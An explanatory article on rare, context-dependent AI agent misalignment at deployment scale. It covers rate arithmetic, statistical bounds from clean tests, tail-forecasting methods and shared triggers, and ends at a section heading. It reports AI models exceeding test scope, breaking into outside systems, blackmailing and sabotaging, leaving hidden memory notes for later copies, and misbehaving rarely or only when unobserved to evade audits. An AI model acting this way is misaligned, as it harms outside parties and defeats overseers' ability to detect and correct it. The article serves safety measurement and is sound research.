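# Rare In-Context Misalignment at Deployment Scale: Large Numbers, Shared Triggers and Aggregate Risk

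## What does it mean for an AI agent to become misaligned within one episode?

In-context misalignment occurs when an AI agent, during a single run, pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its user intended, although the same model does not pursue that goal in most of its runs. AI safety researchers consider it alongside an older worry, that a model might hold a bad goal all the time. Companies run a single model in millions of sessions, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still occur within a week of use. If many agents read the same web page or file, whatever goes wrong in one may go wrong in the others for the same reason.

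### Fixed weights, many copies

An AI agent is a large language model with tools attached. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and, in the agents that companies run today, generally don't change while the model is in use. Given some text, the model computes how likely each possible continuation is, and ordinary software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the continuation is a command, such as to run a program or fetch a web page, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. A coding agent fixing a difficult bug may repeat this loop hundreds of times.

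An episode is one such run, from its first instruction to its end. Its context is everything the model reads during the run, including instructions, files, web pages, tool results and its own earlier output. An operator can run ten thousand copies with identical weights at once, one reading a tax return and another a server log. Differences in their behavior come from the context or from random sampling, at least until copies start leaving notes for each other in shared files, as some do.

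An agent can start pursuing an unintended goal partway through an episode, even though its weights don't change, because each output depends on a context that changes at every step. The dissertation *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* models this as a feedback loop, in which the agent acts on the world and then responds to the results. Such loops can amount to optimisation, with harmful side effects, even without any training signal. The dissertation calls this in-context reward hacking. For example, an agent that writes posts for a company, reads how many people responded, and writes again can produce angrier posts without being trained to provoke outrage. People disagree about whether the goal in such a case is new or was latent in the weights until the context brought it out, but the arithmetic of rates is the same either way.

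### One case of each kind

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, observed in-context misalignment in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI gave the model a capture-the-flag exercise, in which an agent has to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. William Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an attempt to get malicious code into public software by pressuring its maintainer.

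The testers had set the flag as a goal, but nobody had asked for a campaign against an outsider, and in that sense the campaign was an unintended goal. The count therefore excludes 34 runs of the same exercise with the same weights.

Pervasive misalignment is a misaligned goal that the model pursues across most contexts. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues produced something close to this by training a well-behaved model to write insecure code. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the model then behaved badly in general. It advised a bored user to try expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The model arguably acquired a nasty character more than a single goal, but the distinction hardly matters for counting purposes, since the bad behaviour was no longer confined to code.

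The same essay describes a model that is harder to classify. Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude, which they called Hacker Opus, on the worst training environments they could find, with tasks so badly built that they mostly reward cheating. It cheated on graded tasks. On tasks that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. When the researchers added a prompt saying the work would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get the model to do what it had refused. This model's misconduct would be rare in an office where nobody grades anything, and would count as in-context misalignment there, but the same model would misbehave much of the time in a training pipeline where software scores every episode.

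### How Anthropic draws the line, and an objection

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the model Claude Mythos Preview, distinguishes two categories of misalignment. In "coherent" misalignment, a single, broadly consistent misaligned agent drives most of the model's behavior. In "context-dependent" misalignment, the model resembles a collection of sub-agents activated by different contexts. At least one of them is misaligned, but the model may be perfectly safe outside the narrow contexts that activate it. The two categories are ends of a spectrum, and at the context-dependent extreme, a model goes wrong on only one prompt, and even then with low probability. As a rough measure of where a model falls on this spectrum, Anthropic proposes the fraction of all possible inputs that elicit misaligned computation, assuming perfect tools for detecting it.

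By August the vocabulary had shifted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment. It defines misalignment as "a latent property of a specific computation", in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*). The term therefore applies to a piece of processing in a given context. It excludes honest mistakes but can include a computation whose output looks harmless, so a rate of observed behaviour would miss some misalignment in Anthropic's sense.

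Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it does not know about "very unlikely". For unknown context-dependent misalignment, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and thezvi notes that Anthropic is less confident in this claim. One stated limitation of the report is that some context-dependent forms may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

Mowshowitz doubts that misalignment is well divided into context-dependent and pervasive. The narrow context could be "this is neither training nor a test", or a situation in which the model has a lot to gain. A model that looks fine to its evaluators would then misbehave wherever it mattered. He has a point about the labels, since such a model is context-dependent across a set of evaluations and close to pervasive in live use. The objection is less of a problem for counting misaligned episodes, as long as anyone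 who reports a rate also says which episodes it covers.

### One average, many distributions

A per-episode rate is the share of episodes in which a given behaviour occurs, averaged over a stated mix of contexts. Suppose that episodes fall into kinds of context, that kind $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of all episodes, and that an episode of that kind produces the behaviour with probability $q_c$. The rate is then

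$$r = \sum_c w_c\, q_c .$$

When a kind consists of one fixed input, $q_c$ is its elicitation probability, the chance that a response sampled from the model on that input shows the behaviour. Very different sets of $w$ and $q$ can give the same $r$. In each row here, $r$ is one in a million.

| Where the risk sits | Chance per episode in those contexts | Overall rate | Overall rate if those contexts become 100 times as common |
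|---|---|---|---|
| Every context | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | No change (they already make up everything) |
| 1 context in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 context in 1,000,000 | Near certainty | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Over a million episodes, each of these models misbehaves about once on average, so a developer who looks only at the total cannot tell them apart. Re-running the input from the one bad episode would help, because the misbehaviour almost certainly does not recur under the top row but recurs nearly every time under the bottom row. If the rare input from the bottom row reached every agent on the same morning, close to 100 per cent of them would misbehave that morning.

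Something like the case in the bottom row has happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found these four and no others of similar severity, a rate of about one in 120 million. But all four came from cybersecurity evaluations that one partner had built. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access during a cyber evaluation. It found three of the four cases, a rate of one in 47,000, which is about 2,500 times higher.

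Neither number is an estimate of what customers would encounter. The larger pool mixes red-team work, training environments, subagent logs and evaluations. Anthropic first filtered it for signs of internet access, so it must contain many transcripts where this kind of break-in was impossible.

Researchers can also build contexts where $q$ is close to one. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 attempted to blackmail an executive in 96 of 100 runs of a set-up with fictional company emails. It warns that the scenario deliberately left few alternatives and that the figure is no guide to everyday use. Several later Claude models scored zero on the same test, though Anthropic cautioned that prior knowledge of the test could have influenced the results. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues,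 2026) reports that models in new scenarios sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. In one of these scenarios, according to Exame, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised interventions in 19 of 20 runs. These experiments measure $q$ in contexts the researchers chose, but they don't measure $w$, the share of ordinary work that resembles those contexts.

The mix can also change while the weights stay the same. As an exercise, Anthropic trained a model to slip bugs into code only after it had worked across several contexts with the same external memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit missed this behaviour, but its monitoring detected it. Anthropic notes that nothing in its current internal use triggers the behaviour, so the rate there is effectively zero, but that a new tool or a new way of running the agent could change this.

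The fraction of possible inputs that cause misalignment can differ from the rate of misalignment per episode, because only the rate accounts for how often each input arises. For example, an odd line in a standard instruction file may appear in every episode a company runs, even though inputs containing that line are a tiny fraction of all possible inputs.

### Per query, per action, per episode or per hour

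"One in a million" also needs a unit, which could be a query (a single request to the model), an action (a single command that the software carries out), an episode, or an hour of agent work. These rates are nearly the same for a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but they differ enormously for agents. The sessions in Anthropic's four break-ins involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, an article on the company's stock-market filing of October 2026. If the chance of going wrong is one in a million per action, it is one in 500,000 for an episode of two actions and about one in 200 for an episode of 5,000 actions.

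That conversion assumes that every action is equally risky, and there is reason to doubt it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that some behaviours appear only over time, with long-horizon goals, repeated interactions or conflicting instructions, and that short benchmarks may miss them. If so, multiplying a rate from one-hour tasks by 34 would probably understate the risk of a 34-hour session. Counting actions can also overstate the risk, because bad actions cluster. An agent that has become misaligned may take 200 bad actions in a row, and a per-action rate cannot distinguish that one episode from 200 episodes with one bad action each.

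The episode is the most natural unit for asking how often an agent *becomes* misaligned, since the context carries a goal from one action to the next. But a ten-second lookup and a day and a half of hacking each count as one episode, so a per-episode rate means little without the episode lengths. Subagents complicate the count further. A main agent may start dozens of helpers, each with its own context and therefore its own episode, and all of them take their instructions from the same parent.

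### Large numbers and shared triggers

If misalignment occurs in one in a million episodes, ten million episodes a year will produce ten cases on average, and a developer has to establish that rate from far fewer than ten million tests. The episodes may also have a shared trigger, meaning an input, event or condition that reaches many of them and raises the chance of misalignment in each. The average could then still be ten cases a year, but with ten thousand cases in one year out of a thousand and none in the others.

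In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (2025), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that a disposition that is rare at the start of a deployment could become common if the AI occasionally writes it into a long-term memory that it reads in later episodes. His example is an AI that, in some contexts, objects to how its laboratory handles AI welfare. It usually does something trivial about this, but occasionally it leaves a note for later copies in a memory bank that humans cannot read. An audit before release would find the model aligned, because at that point it almost always is.

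Mallen's 2026 follow-up, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, puts more weight on rarity. Misalignment might arise only on inputs that exist in deployment, such as unusually ambitious real-world tasks, so pre-release tests might not reveal it. One objection is that current models are "in some sense stateless" and see only their present input. Mallen answers that tampering with that input may be enough to spread misalignment. He considers this the most plausible near-term route to a consistently adversarial model, though still quite unlikely with the models of the time.

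In its April assessment, Anthropic argued that many small misaligned acts could add up to something catastrophic. If the misalignment depended on context, however, a model could coordinate those acts only if its early misbehaviour gained significant control over what it read in later episodes, or if the same triggers were reliably present in many similar contexts. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argued in August 2026 that the second condition is realistic. He was writing after a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He noted that agents in high-risk work share environments, such as a laboratory's single code repository, and that a feature of the environment that makes one agent misaligned could do the same to all of them.

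By Anderson's account, even the nine runs out of 43 may not be independent, because copies of Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across evaluation runs. He concludes that a safety case would fail if it rested on evidence that models lack coherent goals across contexts. He thinks these correlated failures are less dangerous than schemers that coordinate on purpose, but that laboratories and outside assessors still underestimate them.

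## What does a rate measured in testing say about millions of episodes?

Correlated failures are easiest to understand against a simpler case, in which each episode goes wrong or stays clean regardless of what happens in the others. Suppose a model runs $N$ such episodes, each with the same small probability $p$ of in-context misalignment. The expected number of misaligned episodes is $N \times p$. One episode stays clean with probability $1-p$ and all of them do with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one misaligned episode is

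$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-Np}.$$

At a rate of one in a million, 10 million episodes a day would produce an average of 10 cases a day. The count would be between 4 and 17 on about 97% of days, and a day with no cases would occur about once in 60 years. Much lower rates would still produce cases at this volume.

| Per-episode rate | Expected events a day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
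|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 99.995% | Near certainty |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.1 | 10% | Near certainty |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | 1% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 31% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 4% |

A developer who can tolerate a few bad episodes will care about the expected count. For a failure that must never happen, the last column matters more, and keeping its yearly chance under one per cent would require a rate below about one in 360 billion. The last two columns also assume that episodes fail independently, which isn't true if they share a trigger.

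### Agent traffic and published rates

A popular agent could realistically run on the order of ten million episodes a day. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex, its agent for coding and other office work, had more than 5 million weekly users in June. About half had more than one task running at once on a given day, up from under a third in mid-April, according to Help Net Security's *Codex knowledge work expands into research, reports, and spreadsheets* (2026). *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of the year. None of these figures counts episodes, but if each weekly user starts ten a week, 5 million users produce about 7 million a day, plus any run by subagents.

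Published rates of misbehaviour come in several units, and most of the behaviours are mild. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives rates for OpenAI's GPT-5 models in ChatGPT per 100,000 assistant turns, where a turn is one reply. According to an automated grader, GPT-5.4 produced extremist content in 4.6 of every 100,000 turns and engaged in "calculator hacking" in 35.2, using its web browser to do a calculation and behaving as if it had run a search.

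Anthropic's April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview has a figure closer to in-context misalignment. The model occasionally ignored instructions to get round a technical obstacle, usually openly. Anthropic's monitoring found it being dishonest about this, or trying to make it harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002 per cent of completions, or two in a million. A completion is one response from the model, so an agent produces many in an episode.

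| Behaviour | Published rate | Expected number per 10 million of the same unit |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking, GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | 35.2 per 100,000 turns | 3,520 |
| Extremist content, GPT-5.4 (Williams and colleagues) | 4.6 per 100,000 turns | 460 |
| Dishonesty about working round an obstacle, or hiding it, Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Under 2 per million completions | Under 20 |
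| Break-ins to outside systems, Claude models (Anthropic's search of past transcripts) | 4 in 481 million transcripts | 0.08, or one every 12 days at 10 million a day |

The last row is only an illustration, because customers' sessions don't resemble the transcripts Anthropic searched. The third row needs converting from completions to episodes. If an episode averages 100 completions, 10 million episodes contain a billion completions, including up to 2,000 of the flagged kind. Those may be concentrated in far fewer than 2,000 episodes.

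Severity matters as much as frequency. A few thousand fake web searches a day is a quality problem, but an attack on a real company every 12 days would be a scandal, even though the attacks would be more than 40,000 times rarer.

### What a clean test can rule out

Developers see the mild behaviours often enough to count them. Tests usually find no severe ones, which leaves the question of how high their rate could still be.

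If the true rate is $p$, then $n$ independent tests all come back clean with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the rate when every test is clean. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so this bound is $p \approx 3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean tests | Highest rate still plausible | Events a day at that rate, with 10 million episodes |
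|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 67 | 150,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 700,000 | 1 in 233,000 | 43 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

Three thousand clean runs would be a large test for an agent, but in a deployment of 10 million episodes a day, that result is compatible with 10,000 misaligned episodes a day. Lowering the upper bound on the misalignment rate to one in a million takes about three million clean runs. At an hour each, that is about 340 years of agent time, though a laboratory can run them in parallel. To show that a deployment will probably produce less than one misaligned episode in total, a developer needs about three times as many clean tests as the deployment has episodes. For a year at 10 million episodes a day, that is about 11 billion tests.

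Published tests are often much smaller. In their laboratory-sabotage scenario, Lynch and colleagues ran each of 12 models 20 times, and ten of the models never committed covert sabotage. Each of those ten could still have a sabotage rate of roughly 15 per cent in that scenario. Lynch and colleagues warn that 20 runs are enough to show that a behaviour recurs but not to rank models by rate.

The highest plausible rate isn't an estimate of the true rate, which may be zero. Estimating a single rate from tests without a failure requires an assumption about which rates were likely beforehand. Williams and colleagues use a standard one, called Jeffreys smoothing, which amounts to adding half a failure to the count. For 3,000 tests without a failure, it gives a rate of one in 6,002, or nearly 1,700 events a day. A perfectly safe model tested 3,000 times would get the same forecast, because the added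 half failure is the only one counted.

The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the plausible rate doubles. The OpenAI team made a weaker assumption when it checked whether GPT-5.4 had brought any new kind of misbehaviour to ChatGPT. Because an auditor may overlook a type of failure that appears once, the team assumed only that its audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times. It also allowed for as many as ten new types. The lowest rate at which it could expect to notice a new type in about 700,000 sampled conversations was 0.00286 per cent, or about one in 35,000, compared with one in 233,000 under the rule of three. The audit found no new types, but one could still occur up to 286 times in every 10 million turns.

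Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10 per cent.

### Forecasting the worst inputs from ordinary ones

A model that refuses a harmful request once might refuse it every time or only 99 times in 100, and a single response can't show which. The elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the harmful behavior, distinguishes the two cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by Anthropic researchers, uses it to forecast failures that never appeared in the paper's tests. The method has four steps.

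1. Sample a set of test queries and measure the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each. Sometimes the model's own output probabilities give this directly, and otherwise the tester samples many answers to the same query and counts the bad ones.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi_i = -\log(-\log p_i)$. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in 100 has −1.53, and one in two has +0.37. Any score, however high, converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so an extrapolation can't produce nonsense.
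3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, work out the share $S$ of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\log S = a\psi + b$, through the ten points. The slope $a$ is negative, since fewer queries reach higher scores.
4. Extend the line. Among $n$ deployment queries the worst should be roughly a 1-in-$n$ query, so setting $S = 1/n$ gives its score, $\psi(n) = -(\log n + b)/a$, and from that its elicitation probability.

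The straight line relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution comes to resemble one of three standard shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, the logarithm of $S$ is close to linear in the score. Jones and colleagues assume their scores have a Gumbel tail, and then check the forecasts.

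Invented numbers show how quickly such a line can climb. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Along the line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor, here two thirds. The worst query in 100,000 then has an elicitation probability of 1.7 per cent, and the worst in 10 million 16 per cent. A tester who sent 1,000 queries and sampled one answer to each would almost certainly not have seen the behaviour.

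The researchers use the fitted tail to forecast the highest elicitation probability of any query in a deployment, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one answer is bad. They call this last quantity "aggregate risk", though it doesn't cover all the harm a deployment might cause. It equals $1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$, the formula from the start of this section with a separate $p_i$ for each query.

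For misuse, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to extract instructions. They then treated 100 to 1,000 queries as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as the deployment. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

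Their test of misaligned actions is closer to in-context misalignment, because nobody in it is trying to make the model misbehave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model, for assistants with various personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers gave a model each prompt, followed by multiple-choice questions with two options. One option was misaligned, such as gaining power, avoiding being taken offline, or copying important information to an outside location. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model would pick the misaligned option. The researchers tested whether a few hundred prompts could predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands.

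For comparison, the researchers fitted a log-normal model, which uses a bell curve for all the scores and doesn't single out the highest ones. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Test | Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
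| Misuse | Share of queries above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Misuse | Chance of at least one bad output, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions | Worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions | Worst system prompt, when no test prompt had passed 50% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Misaligned actions | Share of prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The method's advantage over the log-normal model is largest when it forecasts how often bad inputs occur. The log-normal model, which fits a bell curve to ordinary queries, missed the share of bad system prompts by a factor of more than 10,000 on average, while the method, which fits a line through the top ten, missed it by a factor of about 11. Underestimates are the more dangerous error, and the log-normal model underestimated the worst misuse query 72 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the line.

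For the worst system prompt, the average error in plain probabilities was 0.05 against 0.12. The advantage was smaller in the cases where a developer would need a forecast, when no test prompt had yet made the model prefer the misaligned option. The errors there were 0.14 and 0.18. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives only the first pair of figures.

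The models were Claude 3 and 3.5, long superseded by October 2026, and answering a multiple-choice question about shutdown is very different from running a ten-hour episode. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that such answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended tasks. They also never extrapolated across more than three orders of magnitude. They think going further would take only slightly more extrapolation on the graph, and they may be right, but nobody had checked this against a real deployment of billions of queries.

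A more basic problem is that the line works only when the worst inputs are extreme versions of ordinary ones, so that mildly bad queries give warning of terrible ones. If a model behaves perfectly except when it meets one particular string of text, its ten highest scores in a test without that string reflect only its ordinary behaviour, and extrapolating from them cannot predict how it will respond to the string. In-context misalignment could take either form. The method would suit an agent that cuts corners a little more often as its task gets harder, but it would miss a narrow trigger.

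### Measuring one input more cheaply

The first step also takes many samples. If an input has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, a tester must sample about 10,000 answers to see a single failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this number with importance sampling, an old statistical technique for rare events. They adjust the model's internal activity to make an unsafe but otherwise similar version, and sample answers from that version. To correct for the switch, they weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would give it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would.

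Suppose the unsafe version gives a harmful answer in 100 of 500 samples, and each of those answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. Each harmful answer then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05 failures in 500 samples, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues, in a paper at ICML 2026, report that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of about this size. On benchmarks of misuse and misalignment, their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

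Later in 2026, Pernice and Aranguri claimed in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* that their method needs up to 30 times fewer rollouts. They also use a less safe model, but they mix it with the original in varying proportions. Their unsafe model is a copy of Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with the internal direction responsible for refusals removed. For each new word, they blend the two models' scores for the possible continuations, using a setting $\alpha$ that runs from 0 for the unsafe model to 1 for the original. They found that once compliance drops below 50 per cent, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises. They therefore measure the rate at several blends where failures are common, fit the line, and extend it to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

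The 30-fold reduction in attempts applies to a narrower task than measuring a rate. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests with which Qwen never complied in 100 tries, and asked how well each method could separate those with which it complied at least once in 100,000 tries from those with which it never did. Their method matched brute-force sampling with up to 30 times fewer attempts. It also beat importance sampling, though their version of importance sampling drew directly from the refusal-free model, whereas Angell and colleagues got their gains after tuning the unsafe model for the purpose. Pernice and Aranguri tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, and only single requests. They say that the straight line is an empirical regularity that may not hold elsewhere. They expect the method to extend to any test with a pass or fail result, including long interactions, but they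 didn't try it on those.

Importance sampling is likely to be especially difficult for long episodes, because the correction multiplies together one probability ratio for each word the model produces, and small differences compound. If the two models' probabilities differ by 1 per cent on each of 1,000 words, always in the same direction, the correction for the whole answer is a factor of about 21,000. An agent that works for ten hours produces far more than 1,000 words. With corrections this large, one or two sampled episodes can dominate the estimate.

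All these techniques need somebody to produce the failure somewhere, in an altered model if not in the original. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, sets out a way to avoid this. It argues that testers may be unable to find a single input that causes a catastrophe even though such inputs exist, and proposes estimating the probability from the model's internal structure instead. Suppose that an action is catastrophic only if 20 separate internal quantities are all too large at once, and each is too large on one input in 100. If the 20 vary independently, the probability is $10^{-40}$, which is far too small to establish by sampling. This estimate depends on presuming independence, and a good part of ARC's research was about when that is reasonable.

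In experiments later that year, ARC studied a version of the problem small enough to measure. The behaviour was a single output token (a word or part of one), the models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model about 65,000 times, which in most cases was too few for plain sampling to find an example. Importance sampling, which here shifted the inputs towards those likely to produce the token, beat the methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and both beat plain sampling. ARC still preferred extrapolation in principle, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a positive example. ARC gave the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that yields a chosen output, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate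 of how often that output occurs.

By 2026, a developer could use a moderate amount of compute to estimate the probability that a given input produces a short harmful answer, even when that probability is roughly one in 10,000 or lower. In the formula $r = \sum_c w_c q_c$, these methods help estimate $q_c$, the chance of misbehaviour in a given kind of context. The weights $w_c$, the share of real use in each kind of context, must come from another source.

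### Do test inputs resemble deployment inputs?

Every calculation so far has assumed that the tests have the same mix of contexts as the deployment. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and leave departures from it to later work, and the rule of three also depends on it. Suppose three million tests without misalignment have bounded the rate at one in a million. A new tool then appears in one episode in 1,000 and causes misalignment in one of every 100 episodes that use it. At 10 million episodes a day, the tool would cause 100 misaligned episodes daily, ten times the maximum implied by the tests.

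Williams and colleagues tried to remove the mismatch by testing on real traffic. They took ChatGPT conversations from one model's deployment, cut each off after a user's message, had the next model write the reply, and graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they graded the new model's real replies in the same way. Across three releases and 60 comparisons, the forecast rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the rates measured after release. When a behaviour's rate rose or fell by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for OpenAI's usual test on difficult prompts. That comparison includes only disallowed content, such as harassment or extremism, because the usual test doesn't cover misaligned actions.

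However, the simulation did not clearly beat a simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and a statistical test found no overall advantage. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by half or more between the models, but in only three of the nine where the rate changed less.

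The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, at 1.7 per 100,000 turns when the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from the test environment, which used a different software pipeline to generate replies than production did. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the production environment, the largest error from using the previous model's conversations would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging for ordinary chat, where people's requests change little from month to month, but it may not hold for agents. The forecasts also excluded Codex, corporate accounts and conversations with attached files.

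Agents are difficult to test because each episode depends on the state of files, servers and websites. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. OpenAI instead had a second model simulate the tools, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only network connections. On about 120,000 internal Codex sessions, a third model tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator lacked these resources and 49.5 per cent when it had them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

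Outsiders without production data can still forecast rates, but less accurately. The same team's average error was 2.4-fold using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, against 1.75-fold using recent private data. A separate OpenAI analysis found that 95 per cent of WildChat forecasts came within about a factor of 11 of the production rate. An error that large is tolerable for a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 turns, but for a catastrophic behaviour it could mean an event every year instead of every decade.

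The way people use agents changes quickly. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. A test set of sessions sampled in January would have contained few such tasks, and an agent has more chances to pick up a strange goal in a longer task.

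Models can also often tell a test from real use. When Williams and colleagues had a copy of GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests, it classified as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts in every group of conventional tests and 5.4 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result bounds its rate of misbehaviour in tests but not in deployment. It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos Preview's internal representations of being under evaluation, some misbehaviour increased modestly, chiefly cooperation with harmful instructions, with limited effect on deception or power-seeking. In the sabotage scenario, Lynch and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged covertly in seven of the 12 runs where it mentioned that this might be a test and in four of the eight where it didn't.

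A capable model could in principle go further and choose its own $p$, misbehaving so seldom that an audit would probably miss it. Anthropic tested this by asking models to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 acted at roughly the right rate when the prompt contained an obvious source of randomness, such as a random identifier, and the model was given a strategy for using it. Mythos Preview did worse. In more realistic conditions, without that help, none of the models ever acted. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the models can't carry out the strategy for now, though it can't rule out that they underperformed deliberately.

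The clearest example of a test that missed the relevant context is the exercise described earlier, in which Anthropic's audit failed to catch a model that slipped bugs into code only after several contexts had shared a memory file. Audits had caught the misaligned model in each of the three previous exercises. Anthropic had chosen a behaviour that audits would find hard to detect, but it had not trained the model to conceal the behaviour or to avoid mentioning it in unfamiliar contexts.

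If none of an audit's sessions builds up such a file, the trigger has a weight of zero in the test mix, and three million clean sessions would provide no more evidence about it than three. Fitting a line through the top ten scores wouldn't help either, because none of the tested inputs comes near the condition. Estimating the rate with an unsafe variant of the model would work only if somebody already suspected the memory file and wrote a test around it. Keeping notes between sessions is an ordinary feature of agent products, and Anthropic describes the trigger as plausible in real use.

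Anthropic concludes from the miss that its audits may fail to detect behaviour that occurs rarely or never in the contexts they cover. For narrow, context-dependent misalignment, it therefore relies more on trial use inside the company and on monitoring, which did detect this model. Trial use is real work, so the model has no test to recognise. But it is less varied than use outside the company, and Anthropic concedes that it may not bring out behaviour that emerges only in strange or extreme situations.

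## How does a shared trigger change the arithmetic?

The same unusual situation often reaches many agents at once. If a vendor rewords the error message of a popular tool, every agent that gets that error reads the new wording. If that wording pushes one copy of a model into misbehaviour, it will probably push others too. The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ doesn't apply in this case because it assumes that episodes go wrong independently.

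### Common cause, contagion and coordination

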